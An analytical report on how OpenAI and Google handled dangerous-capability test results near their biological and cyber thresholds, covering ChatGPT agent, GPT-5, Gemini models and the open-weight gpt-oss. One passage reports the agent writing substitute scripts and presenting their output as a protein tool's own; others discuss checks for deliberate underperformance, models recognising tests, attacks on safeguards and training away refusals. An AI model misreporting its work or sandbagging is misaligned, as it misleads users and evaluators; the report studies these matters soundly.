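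OpenAI also hired experts from Signature Science to test whether the agent could help design new biological weapons, an ability associated with Critical, the threshold above High. The experts found that the agent summarised the published literature well but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

SecureBio found the clearest differences from o3 when it had eight people test the helpful-only agent. SecureBio picked hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten, and control questions, which o3 always got right. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones, as o3 did. It did worse than o3 on two unpublished benchmarks, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. But the product had apparently changed during the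 testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches, so these scores are a poor measure of its abilities.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a benchmark of problems that very few scientists can solve. SecureBio gave it ten questions that require a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited a model built for searching. In OpenAI's August results, o3 scored 44% on the whole benchmark.

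Results on practical tasks were similar. The agent got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments in nearly every run, but the August card also reports a perfect score for the helpful-only o3 on that task. The agent partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen despite controls, and avoided an error that had tended to stop earlier models. When it could not install a protein design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

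Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it was better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and could handle several parts of a project in one conversation, from background knowledge to practical help. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level on tasks that do not need many sources, but that on tasks that do, it had some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

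Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated it about as good as a subject-matter expert on questions about biology and protocols, but less reliable at carrying out tasks with software. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and can judge an answer. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skill. The agent also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

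This comes close to the definition of High capability but does not clearly meet it. The definition concerns novices with basic relevant training, and the experts saw the greatest benefit for people with more training. OpenAI had also decided to guard against its models helping experts, which its definition of High does not cover.

The day after the launch, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quoted posts by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, that gave a further reason for caution. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, the agent could supply some of the missing knowledge. He called the risk "very real" but wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice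 to cause severe harm.

OpenAI could hardly have been sure from the tests it had. Its own tests were written questions, and the outside experts worked on a computer, so none of this could give "definitive evidence" of what a novice would achieve in a laboratory. In June, OpenAI had described laboratory studies with novices as research it was still investing in. A reader can therefore infer very little from the absence of definitive evidence about whether the agent was dangerous.

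### The trial with novices

OpenAI ran one controlled trial with novices, and its result is easy to misread. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions related to making either abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. OpenAI reported the average scores with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

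| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference in points, with 95% interval | Gain that OpenAI would have called large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) | About 14 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) | About 16 points |

Both intervals include zero, so it is correct that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. But OpenAI had designed it to detect only a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For the abrin quiz, the calculation goes like this:

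- Standard errors of the averages: 4.3 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 2.2, and 7.9 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 4.0
- Spread of individual scores: 2.2 × √38 ≈ 14, and 4.0 × √48 ≈ 28, or about 23 when pooled
- Observed effect: 5.8 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.25
- Gain needed for an effect of 0.6: 0.6 × 23 ≈ 14 points

An increase in the average from 45% to 55% with the agent would still have fallen short of a large effect. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These high p-values mean only that the trial found no evidence of an effect that large. Showing that the effect was smaller requires the opposite test, which gives p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. So the trial is good evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz, borderline evidence against one on the abrin quiz, and weak evidence against a moderate effect on either.

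The participants also used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so a low score could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its planning trial because it wanted to know what the model could do. OpenAI wanted to know what a novice could get out of the finished product, and it reported the trial as a test of its safeguards, not of the model's ability. The design makes sense for that purpose, but an hour is very short compared with the weeks or months of questioning that OpenAI expected someone trying to cause harm to need. The participants also lacked the "basic relevant training" in OpenAI's formal definition of High capability.

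OpenAI described the exercise as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance". Later in the same document, it wrote less carefully that novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift", and used this to argue that there was a low risk of users collecting dangerous information piece by piece. A one-hour quiz provides little evidence about that risk, because collecting information this way takes patience. OpenAI made the same argument for GPT-5 in August without describing a new trial of this kind.

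### GPT-5 and the models around it

GPT-5 is a group of models. A fast one, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering. Both have smaller versions, and gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel.

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, including when it runs as gpt-5-thinking-pro. It applied the same biological monitoring and enforcement to gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it did not name that model in the decision. It did not name gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, in either the decision or its description of the protections. In one place OpenAI wrote more loosely that it was treating "this launch" as High, but the details it gave apply only to the larger reasoning models.

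OpenAI's own tests again showed little change. The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking could bring together information on all five stages of creating a threat. It scored below ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA and below o3 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI had switched the virology questions to the harder format that Anthropic used, so those scores cannot be compared with July's. The human baseline also changed, from an average of 40% to a median of 22.1%, and every model exceeded it.

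OpenAI added one new test, TroubleshootingBench, to deal with answers leaking onto the web. Scientists wrote up 52 protocols they had used, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes for each protocol. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, or 36.4%. The best model, gpt-5-thinking, scored one percentage point higher than o3, a difference of one or two answers out of 156.

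SecureBio ran its benchmarks ten times on each model. Its scores, with standard deviations, were:

| Benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% ± 1.7% | 42.0% ± 0.9% | 37.7% ± 1.9% | Not reported |
| The same test, text only | 46.0% ± 1.8% | 44.8% ± 3.3% | 40.6% ± 2.5% | 40.4% ± 2.9% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% ± 3.2% | 58.3% ± 2.1% | 42.9% ± 2.6% | 46.0% ± 2.2% |
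| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% ± 1.3% | 49.2% ± 2.1% | 48.2% ± 1.9% | 41.1% ± 1.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% ± 2.9% | 44.1% ± 3.3% | 46.6% ± 2.6% | 47.3% ± 3.1% |

Over the five rows, gpt-5-thinking averaged 47.3% and o3 averaged 47.7%. The results were also similar on longer practical tasks. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking was better than o3 at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening (0.58 against 0.49), worse at writing instructions for a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22), and about as good at designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA (0.825 against 0.830). SecureBio questioned the two models by hand and judged them broadly similar.

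The table also shows that a model's full ability is hard to measure. On human pathogens, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 11 points lower than the ordinary one, and the helpful-only o3 scored 12 points lower. The ordinary models rarely or never refused these questions, so the helpful-only versions had probably lost some ability in the training that removed refusals, or had missed some later improvement. A tester who relied on the helpful-only versions would have underestimated both models.

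Based on these results, OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as still on the cusp of High capability, the phrase it had used since early 2025. It said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

### Why the agent and GPT-5, but not o3?

Soon after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Stein-Perlman pointed out that it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. He complained that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either, but he did not think it was wrong to take precautions with the agent. OpenAI had never explained why o3 would not give a novice meaningful help, even though the model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their own specialties.

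The published results largely support him. In April, o3 scored above the human average in virology, the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge and, on the figures OpenAI gave at the time, the median expert on ProtocolQA. Both o3 and the agent scored below the expert consensus on tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA. OpenAI never published a rule by which these scores put o3 below High but left open whether the agent had reached it.

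The agent's new tools explain part of the difference. SecureBio found that the agent was better than o3 at tasks involving many sources, and someone planning an attack would have many such tasks. This finding gives some support to OpenAI's remark about an "incremental improvement". But tools cannot explain the decision about GPT-5. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-5-thinking was no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI reported no outside finding of new biological capabilities like the agent's. So by August, OpenAI was applying High safeguards to a model with about the same biological ability as o3.

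OpenAI's main argument for treating ChatGPT agent as High was that recent gains, each of which "may appear minor", could together take a model across the threshold. This is a good answer to the weakness in Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared largely because it resembled a model it had already cleared. But the argument does not show at which step a developer should act. OpenAI already knew about the trend in April, when it also thought its models were on the cusp of crossing the threshold, and it could have given the same reason for treating o3 as High.

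The safeguards were more mature by July. OpenAI had run early versions on o3, and the UK AI Security Institute had attacked them over four rounds, starting on that model, while OpenAI fixed the problems the institute found. If the Safety Advisory Group had called o3 High in April, OpenAI would have had to show that its monitor and other protections were good enough, or delay the release. By July, those requirements were much easier to meet. The timing is consistent with OpenAI becoming more willing to apply the label once it could meet the requirements. However, OpenAI never gave this as a reason, and the timing would be the same if it had simply prepared for a threshold it saw coming.

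The documents show that OpenAI changed how it handled unclear evidence. In April, the Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High, and OpenAI released it on that basis. In July, the company said that it lacked definitive evidence but treated ChatGPT agent as High anyway. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the July decision in the same way, according to Nolan. The framework required neither approach, because it left the decision to the Safety Advisory Group's judgement. OpenAI did not say that it had greatly changed the burden of proof, although the evidence about the models had changed only a little.

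GPT-5 shows this most clearly. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly because a later update could take it over the threshold, not because of something it had found in the model. That is sensible, since treating the model as High from the start leaves room for improvements after release, just as a warning margin leaves room for progress between two rounds of tests. But it also makes the label a weaker guide to a model's ability. An outsider who saw that OpenAI had treated o3 as below High and gpt-5-thinking as High would naturally conclude that gpt-5-thinking knew more dangerous biology, and SecureBio's results do not support that.

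OpenAI did not announce that it was reclassifying o3, and in August it still described ChatGPT agent as the first release it had treated as High. But o3 users already faced early versions of the same protections, so the gap between the models was smaller than the labels imply.

### From a lack of ability to a reliance on safeguards

Another reason Stein-Perlman considered the launch of ChatGPT agent a turning point was that OpenAI's safeguards became "load-bearing" for the first time. Until then, OpenAI had argued that its models were safe against biological misuse because they could not give a novice enough help to cause severe harm. o3 had a monitor and training to refuse dangerous requests, but OpenAI's argument did not depend on them. Once OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as possibly able to give that much help, it had to argue that the safeguards would stop users from getting it.

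A developer can show that a model lacks an ability by testing it with its refusals removed, but to show that safeguards work, it has to test how well refusals, monitors, user bans and the security of the weights withstand people trying to defeat them. OpenAI therefore prepared a Safeguards Report for ChatGPT agent, which it had not needed for o3. OpenAI claimed that users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had studied, and that if the safeguards let dangerous help through, it could detect and respond to the misuse in time.

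The arguments also fail in different ways. Tricking a model into answering or stealing its weights does not give it a dangerous ability it lacks, although a thief could train it further. But if the model has the ability and merely refuses to use it, it becomes dangerous as soon as someone defeats its protections. Attackers can keep looking for new methods after release, so a developer cannot show with one round of tests that the protections will hold. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new ways around all its safeguards, and it relied partly on finding and fixing them quickly.

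OpenAI activated the safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether ChatGPT agent could really help a novice cause severe harm. Even if the safeguards failed, the agent might not have been capable enough to give that help. Suppose there was a 20% chance that it was capable enough, and a 10% chance that a determined attacker would get past the safeguards. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. With the same safeguards, the chance would be 10% for a model that definitely had the ability. Safeguards that were good enough for ChatGPT agent may therefore not be good enough for a later model that has clearly crossed the threshold.

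## What happened when Gemini models reached Google's alert thresholds?

Google took precautions even with models it was confident had not reached a CCL, because they had set off an alert. Four Gemini models set off the cyber alert between the spring of 2025 and February 2026. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, also set off the CBRN alert, and Google could not at first decide whether it had reached the CCL.

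### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first cyber alert

In early 2025 Google had two CCLs for cyberattacks. A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with weak security, for instance by carrying them out itself. The alerts concerned the other level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which covers help with attacks on harder targets, such as well-defended companies or critical national infrastructure. The tenfold cut in costs described earlier applies to this second level.

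Google tested for both levels with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model tries to break into a simulated computer system to retrieve hidden information. Easy challenges suit a college student, medium ones a graduate student and hard ones an experienced professional. The autonomous offence suite tests for the autonomy level. The key skills benchmark consisted of 48 challenges from an outside supplier, covering reconnaissance, building and using tools, and staying hidden. Google uses this benchmark as a stand-in for uplift because automating even part of this work could make an attack cheaper.

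| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence suite, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Suite retired |
| Autonomous offence suite, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Suite retired |
| Autonomous offence suite, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Suite retired |
| Key skills, easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Not the focus of testing |
| Key skills, medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 | Not the focus of testing |
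| Key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 (some challenges made harder) | 11 of 12 |
| New end-to-end attacks | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | 0 of 13 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the hard key skills challenges, half of the total. In its Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google DeepMind judged that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but had not reached either of the cyber critical capability levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind did not publish the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether six just met the threshold or far exceeded it.

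Google promised to test more often and to speed up its work on mitigations. By August, it had deployed mitigations and was still testing at the higher frequency, which it did not specify.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, well before it released the full results. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated on 9 May, Google DeepMind said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. That report covers versions of the model up to 5 June, so it must have come out more than nine weeks after the launch.

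These dates do not show when Google learned of the alert. They do show that Google could give the public access to a model labelled "preview" before reporting on it in full, although an attacker can use a preview as easily as a finished product. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of its policy, has since tied testing to an earlier point. It commits the company to assess a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It does not commit the company to a date for publishing the assessment.

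### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the CBRN alert

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on it because it differed so much from the 2.5 Pro models. This time Google published the results on launch day, 1 August 2025.

Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark that Google reported. Google's specialists also asked it open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and some were precise enough to be potentially useful to an attacker. But it did not consistently or completely get past all the key bottlenecks, the difficult steps that an attack needs to succeed.

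Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost the same words, and that model had not set off the CBRN alert. The main new evidence for Deep Think was an expert red-teaming exercise. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios, looking at everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker.

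The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for declaring that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. Because the exercise was an addition, some of the difference between Deep Think and 2.5 Pro may come from more thorough testing rather than a more dangerous model. Google did not publish the experts' estimates, and it withheld the details of the scenarios to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much uplift counted as "substantial", or how far the 15 experts agreed on it.

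Independent specialist groups tested the model with their own methods and reported more mixed findings. Deep Think was good at distilling complex questions, planned better than earlier models and sometimes gave specific help that a person could act on. But its answers varied, and some contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes are important for the CCL, which concerns people with few resources, because a novice who misses one will build on it. The testers' results were still interim when Google released the model.

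### Why Google wrote that it needed more evaluation

Google's summary of Deep Think's results listed seven CCLs. Google wrote that the model had not reached six of them, and that deciding on the seventh, CBRN, required more evaluation.

In cybersecurity, Deep Think failed most of the challenges that Google considered representative of real attacks. In machine learning research, the model did not even reach the alert threshold. Google had no comparable failure to cite for CBRN, where experts saw the model give substantial help at some stages and outside testers saw a mix of progress and familiar weaknesses.

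To reach the CCL, a model must substantially increase a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event, and help with some stages of an attack may not be enough. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model doubles the chance at two of the stages, the overall chance rises fourfold, to about 0.97%. Whether that increase is substantial depends on how much weight one gives to the fourfold rise and how much to the small absolute chance. It also depends on the starting figure, on which Google's experts differed. If the novice has no chance of completing one stage and the model can't help with it, the overall chance stays at zero however much the model helps with the other four.

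Google left open whether Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL) and added mitigations. If it had required proof of danger, it would have counted the model as below the CCL. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case supporting the mitigations before launch, although the framework then in force required a safety case only for a model that had reached the CCL. Google later concluded that Deep Think had been below the level.

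### How "cannot rule out" differs from an alert

In August Google wrote that it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL). By November it had made "cannot rule out being at the CCL" a formal designation. Unlike an alert, which concerns the future, the designation applies to the model Google has just tested.

In the earlier example, the danger level is 80, the alert threshold is 55, and tests can understate a model's ability by up to 10 points. A model that scores 60 is therefore at most at 70, so the developer can rule out that it is dangerous now. The developer can't rule this out for a model that scores 72, because it could be at 82.

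| Score on the example scale | Verdict | Gemini model with this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 55 | Alert threshold not reached | Gemini 3 Pro for CBRN |
| 55 to 69 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro for cyber |
| 70 to 79 | Cannot rule out being at the CCL | Deep Think for CBRN, in August 2025 |
| 80 or above | CCL reached | None of these models |

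Google's method has the same two parts, although Google does not have a single scale like this and the scores in the table are not measurements of the models. Google DeepMind explained in November that it allows for uncertainty in its tests and in its understanding of the threats when it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL. The alert threshold also requires an allowance for progress.

The two verdicts also call for different responses. After an alert, a developer needs to watch the next model and prepare safeguards. If it cannot rule out that a model is at the CCL, it needs safeguards on that model, and only better evidence about the same model can settle the question. A developer with poor tests will have more models in this position. If tests on the example scale could understate ability by 20 points, a score of 60 would be enough to put a model there. The designation therefore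 partly reflects the quality of the developer's evidence, so a company that wants to lift the restrictions has a reason to improve its tests.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the two-stage cyber test

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, compared with the 6 of 12 Google listed for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had a second test ready. Without it, the near-perfect score might have left Google in the same position as with Deep Think and CBRN, because it could learn little more from the old professional-level challenges.

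The key skills challenges test one difficult task at a time, such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known vulnerability. Google expected these challenges to become too easy for models soon, so it worked with the same outside supplier on 13 harder and more realistic ones that simulate complete attacks. A model might have to gather information about a target, exploit a weakness to get in, map the internal network, and exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the 13. Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and kept its mitigations in place as a precaution.

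The model's results on the key skills challenges set off the alert, and Google used the end-to-end challenges to help decide whether the model had gone beyond the alert threshold. Cybersecurity experts review both sets of results before making that decision. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, including basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but had more difficulty with hard tasks.

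A score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, because Google counts a challenge as solved if even one attempt succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts per challenge, according to appendix figures. If a model had a 50% chance of completing each stage of a four-stage attack, a single attempt would succeed only 6% of the time (0.5⁴), but at least one of 75 independent attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. So when a model fails every attempt at every challenge, there must usually be some stage it can hardly ever complete.

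The test still had only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to solve a fifth of all such attacks would have about a 5% chance of solving none of the 13. Google also called the results preliminary. The zero score is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform. Google ran automated checks for this in every risk area and found no examples, although the model identified its environment as artificial in some transcripts from other tests.

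The harder problem is that the CCL concerns uplift, and an attacker does not have to leave the whole job to the model. A skilled person could complete the stage the model fails at and leave the rest to it. Google recognised a related problem in August, when it wrote that its autonomous suite could not rule out the uplift level because people might get help with phases the suite did not cover. The new challenges cover all seven main attack types in Google's analysis, which closes much of that gap, but the problem of scoring only complete attacks remains. Google did not publish how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed before it failed.

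A model that scores zero on complete attacks could still make them much cheaper. Google divides an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Suppose each phase accounts for a seventh of the cost, and a model can do the first six at almost no cost but cannot do the last. It would score zero on every complete attack, but a person who used it and did the last phase themselves would cut the total cost about sevenfold, which is close to the tenfold reduction in the old CCL.

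There is no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was this capable. Besides counting completed challenges, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every phase and how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. Google used these estimates to interpret the test results, but it did not publish the cost reduction it calculated for Gemini 3 Pro.

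The standard had also become harder to check from outside, because a judgement about how attackers will behave had replaced a number. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 of its framework to 22 September 2025, between the releases of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. The cyber CCL it applied in November no longer included a tenfold reduction. A model now reaches the level if it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to what people care about, since a large saving on an attack that nobody would attempt does no harm.

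The two-stage design works only if the harder test exists before models have solved the easier one. With 11 of the 12 challenges in the hard key skills set solved, only one was left to show further improvement. If Google had started building the end-to-end challenges only after seeing that score, it would have had to delay the release, leave the verdict open, or decide with weaker evidence. Google had no equivalent second test in biology for Deep Think, and it left that verdict open.

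The same problem will return when a model starts to complete the end-to-end challenges. Google will then need to either have a third test ready or acknowledge that the model may have reached the CCL. Building harder tests in advance costs money for a risk that may seem remote, and the designers have to guess what future models will find difficult. A company might also keep adding harder tests and always find one that its latest model fails. To guard against this, it could state before testing what score on the new challenges would count as reaching the CCL. Google did not publish such a score for the 13 challenges.

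### Why Deep Think scored 4 of 12

Deep Think's score of 4 on the hard key skills hacking challenges cannot be compared directly with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6, mainly because Google changed the test. After the 2.5 Pro results, Google made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered older models' scores. On the revised set, Google found that Deep Think did better than the 2.5 Pro models.

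This does not explain why Google again gave the Gemini 2.5 models a score of 6 of 12 in November. It may have carried over the original figure, or the models may have solved more of the revised challenges because they had more attempts. Google had allowed each 2.5 Pro model 50 attempts per challenge in August, and it allowed 2.5 Pro 100 in November. More attempts can raise the score of an unchanged model. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 39% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 50 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. Google did not say which explanation was right.

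Google warned that its results for Gemini 3 Pro were not strictly comparable with older ones, because the newer model had more attempts, longer runs and better tools, including web search. Gemini 3 Pro's 75 attempts were more than Deep Think's 50 but fewer than 2.5 Pro's 100, so the number of attempts cannot explain its lead over 2.5 Pro. The extra tools and longer runs might explain some of it. Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google counted both as solved because its experts thought that the shortcuts made the work only slightly easier and that the model could probably have managed without them. Excluding those two challenges, the score would be 9 of 12, still a clear improvement on 6.

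Google said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping the test the same. That is the right priority for a release decision, because weak tools would make a dangerous model look safe. But a developer also needs to know how fast its models are improving to decide how far below the CCL to set the alert. Rerunning a few older models with the new tools would help with both accurate measurement and tracking improvement. Without that comparison, Google cannot tell how much of the rise from 6 to 11 came from the model and how much came from the way Google ran the test.

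### The cyber alert in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which covers its next major model, dates from February. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, Google reported that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached an alert threshold, but did not reach a CCL. Google kept its mitigations active.

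Gemini 3.1 Pro was the fourth model in under a year to reach Google's cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. An alert that goes off every time no longer distinguishes one model from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, yet both got this same result. Once the first model has crossed the alert threshold, it is more useful to know how much margin remains before the CCL, which a yes-or-no alert doesn't show.

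Google addressed part of this problem in version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026. The company may test more often or move an alert threshold if models are improving too fast for the existing safety buffer. It may also respond to an alert by updating the threshold, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL. Resetting an alert that goes off too early makes sense because people learn to ignore a constant alarm, but the same rule would let a company respond to a warning by making the next one less likely. Google did not define "distant", so outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change to judge whether a reset was justified.

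The April framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to significant harm but not to the severe harm that defines a CCL. They differ from alert thresholds because a model at a tracked level already poses a risk that Google has to assess and reduce. Google set tracked levels for CBRN and for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It did not set one for cyberattacks, so the alert threshold remained the only formal marker below the cyber CCL.

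Over the summer Google released smaller and faster models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, which covers one of them, refers back to the safety evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Relying on an earlier evaluation is reasonable if the new model is less capable in the relevant area, but much less so if it is better at tasks useful to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that in July Google released another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with stronger safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. Google had been applying stronger safeguards as a precaution since 2025, so their use is not evidence that a model has reached a CCL.

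Google then changed who got access first. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and offered it first to selected cyber defenders, with guardrail-free access for those it had vetted (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It did the same in October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu presented as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that defenders got access first.

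The staged releases do not show that either Gemini 4 model reached the cyber CCL, because giving defenders a head start would also make sense for a model that was only close to it. By Google's assessment, none of the models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber CCL, but that finding does not apply to stronger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a new assessment of Argon against the cyber CCL.

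## How were near-threshold results handled by other developers and for other risks?

Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think ran on computers their developers controlled, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could respond to an unclear test result by putting filters and monitors between the model and its users. In summer 2025, OpenAI also had to assess a model whose weights it planned to release publicly, and xAI released a model with high biology scores before publishing any safety results.

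### gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI could not recall

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters that a hosted service runs as separate programs, and can also train the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

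This affects how large the warning margin has to be. In the earlier example, a developer allowed 15 points for progress before the next round of tests, when it could add protections if the model needed them. Once outsiders have downloaded a model, the developer can't add protections to their copies after a later round of tests. They can also keep improving those copies with new tools and training methods, so the developer has to estimate before release how capable anyone could ever make the model.

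*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced its ability only slightly. They then trained one version further on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI kept both versions private.

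The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below o3 on the rest of OpenAI's own tests. It averaged about the same as o3 on SecureBio's four benchmarks, though SecureBio found it less reliable and thorough overall. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version was below the High threshold.

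That conclusion relies on o3 being below High, which OpenAI had never properly explained. It also fits badly with OpenAI's decision two days later to treat gpt-5-thinking as High, since that model also scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's benchmarks. OpenAI could reply that it was preparing for its own later updates to GPT-5. It could also point out that gpt-oss did worse on practical laboratory questions, although it had treated ChatGPT agent as High when that model also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. A company would normally want a wider margin for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, because it cannot undo the release.

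However, treating a hosted model as High meant running filters and monitors that OpenAI had already built. gpt-oss would probably not have been released if it had been treated as High, since no comparable protections would remain once people downloaded it. Removing hazardous material before training is one measure whose effects do remain in the downloaded weights. OpenAI had done this, and had also cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut.

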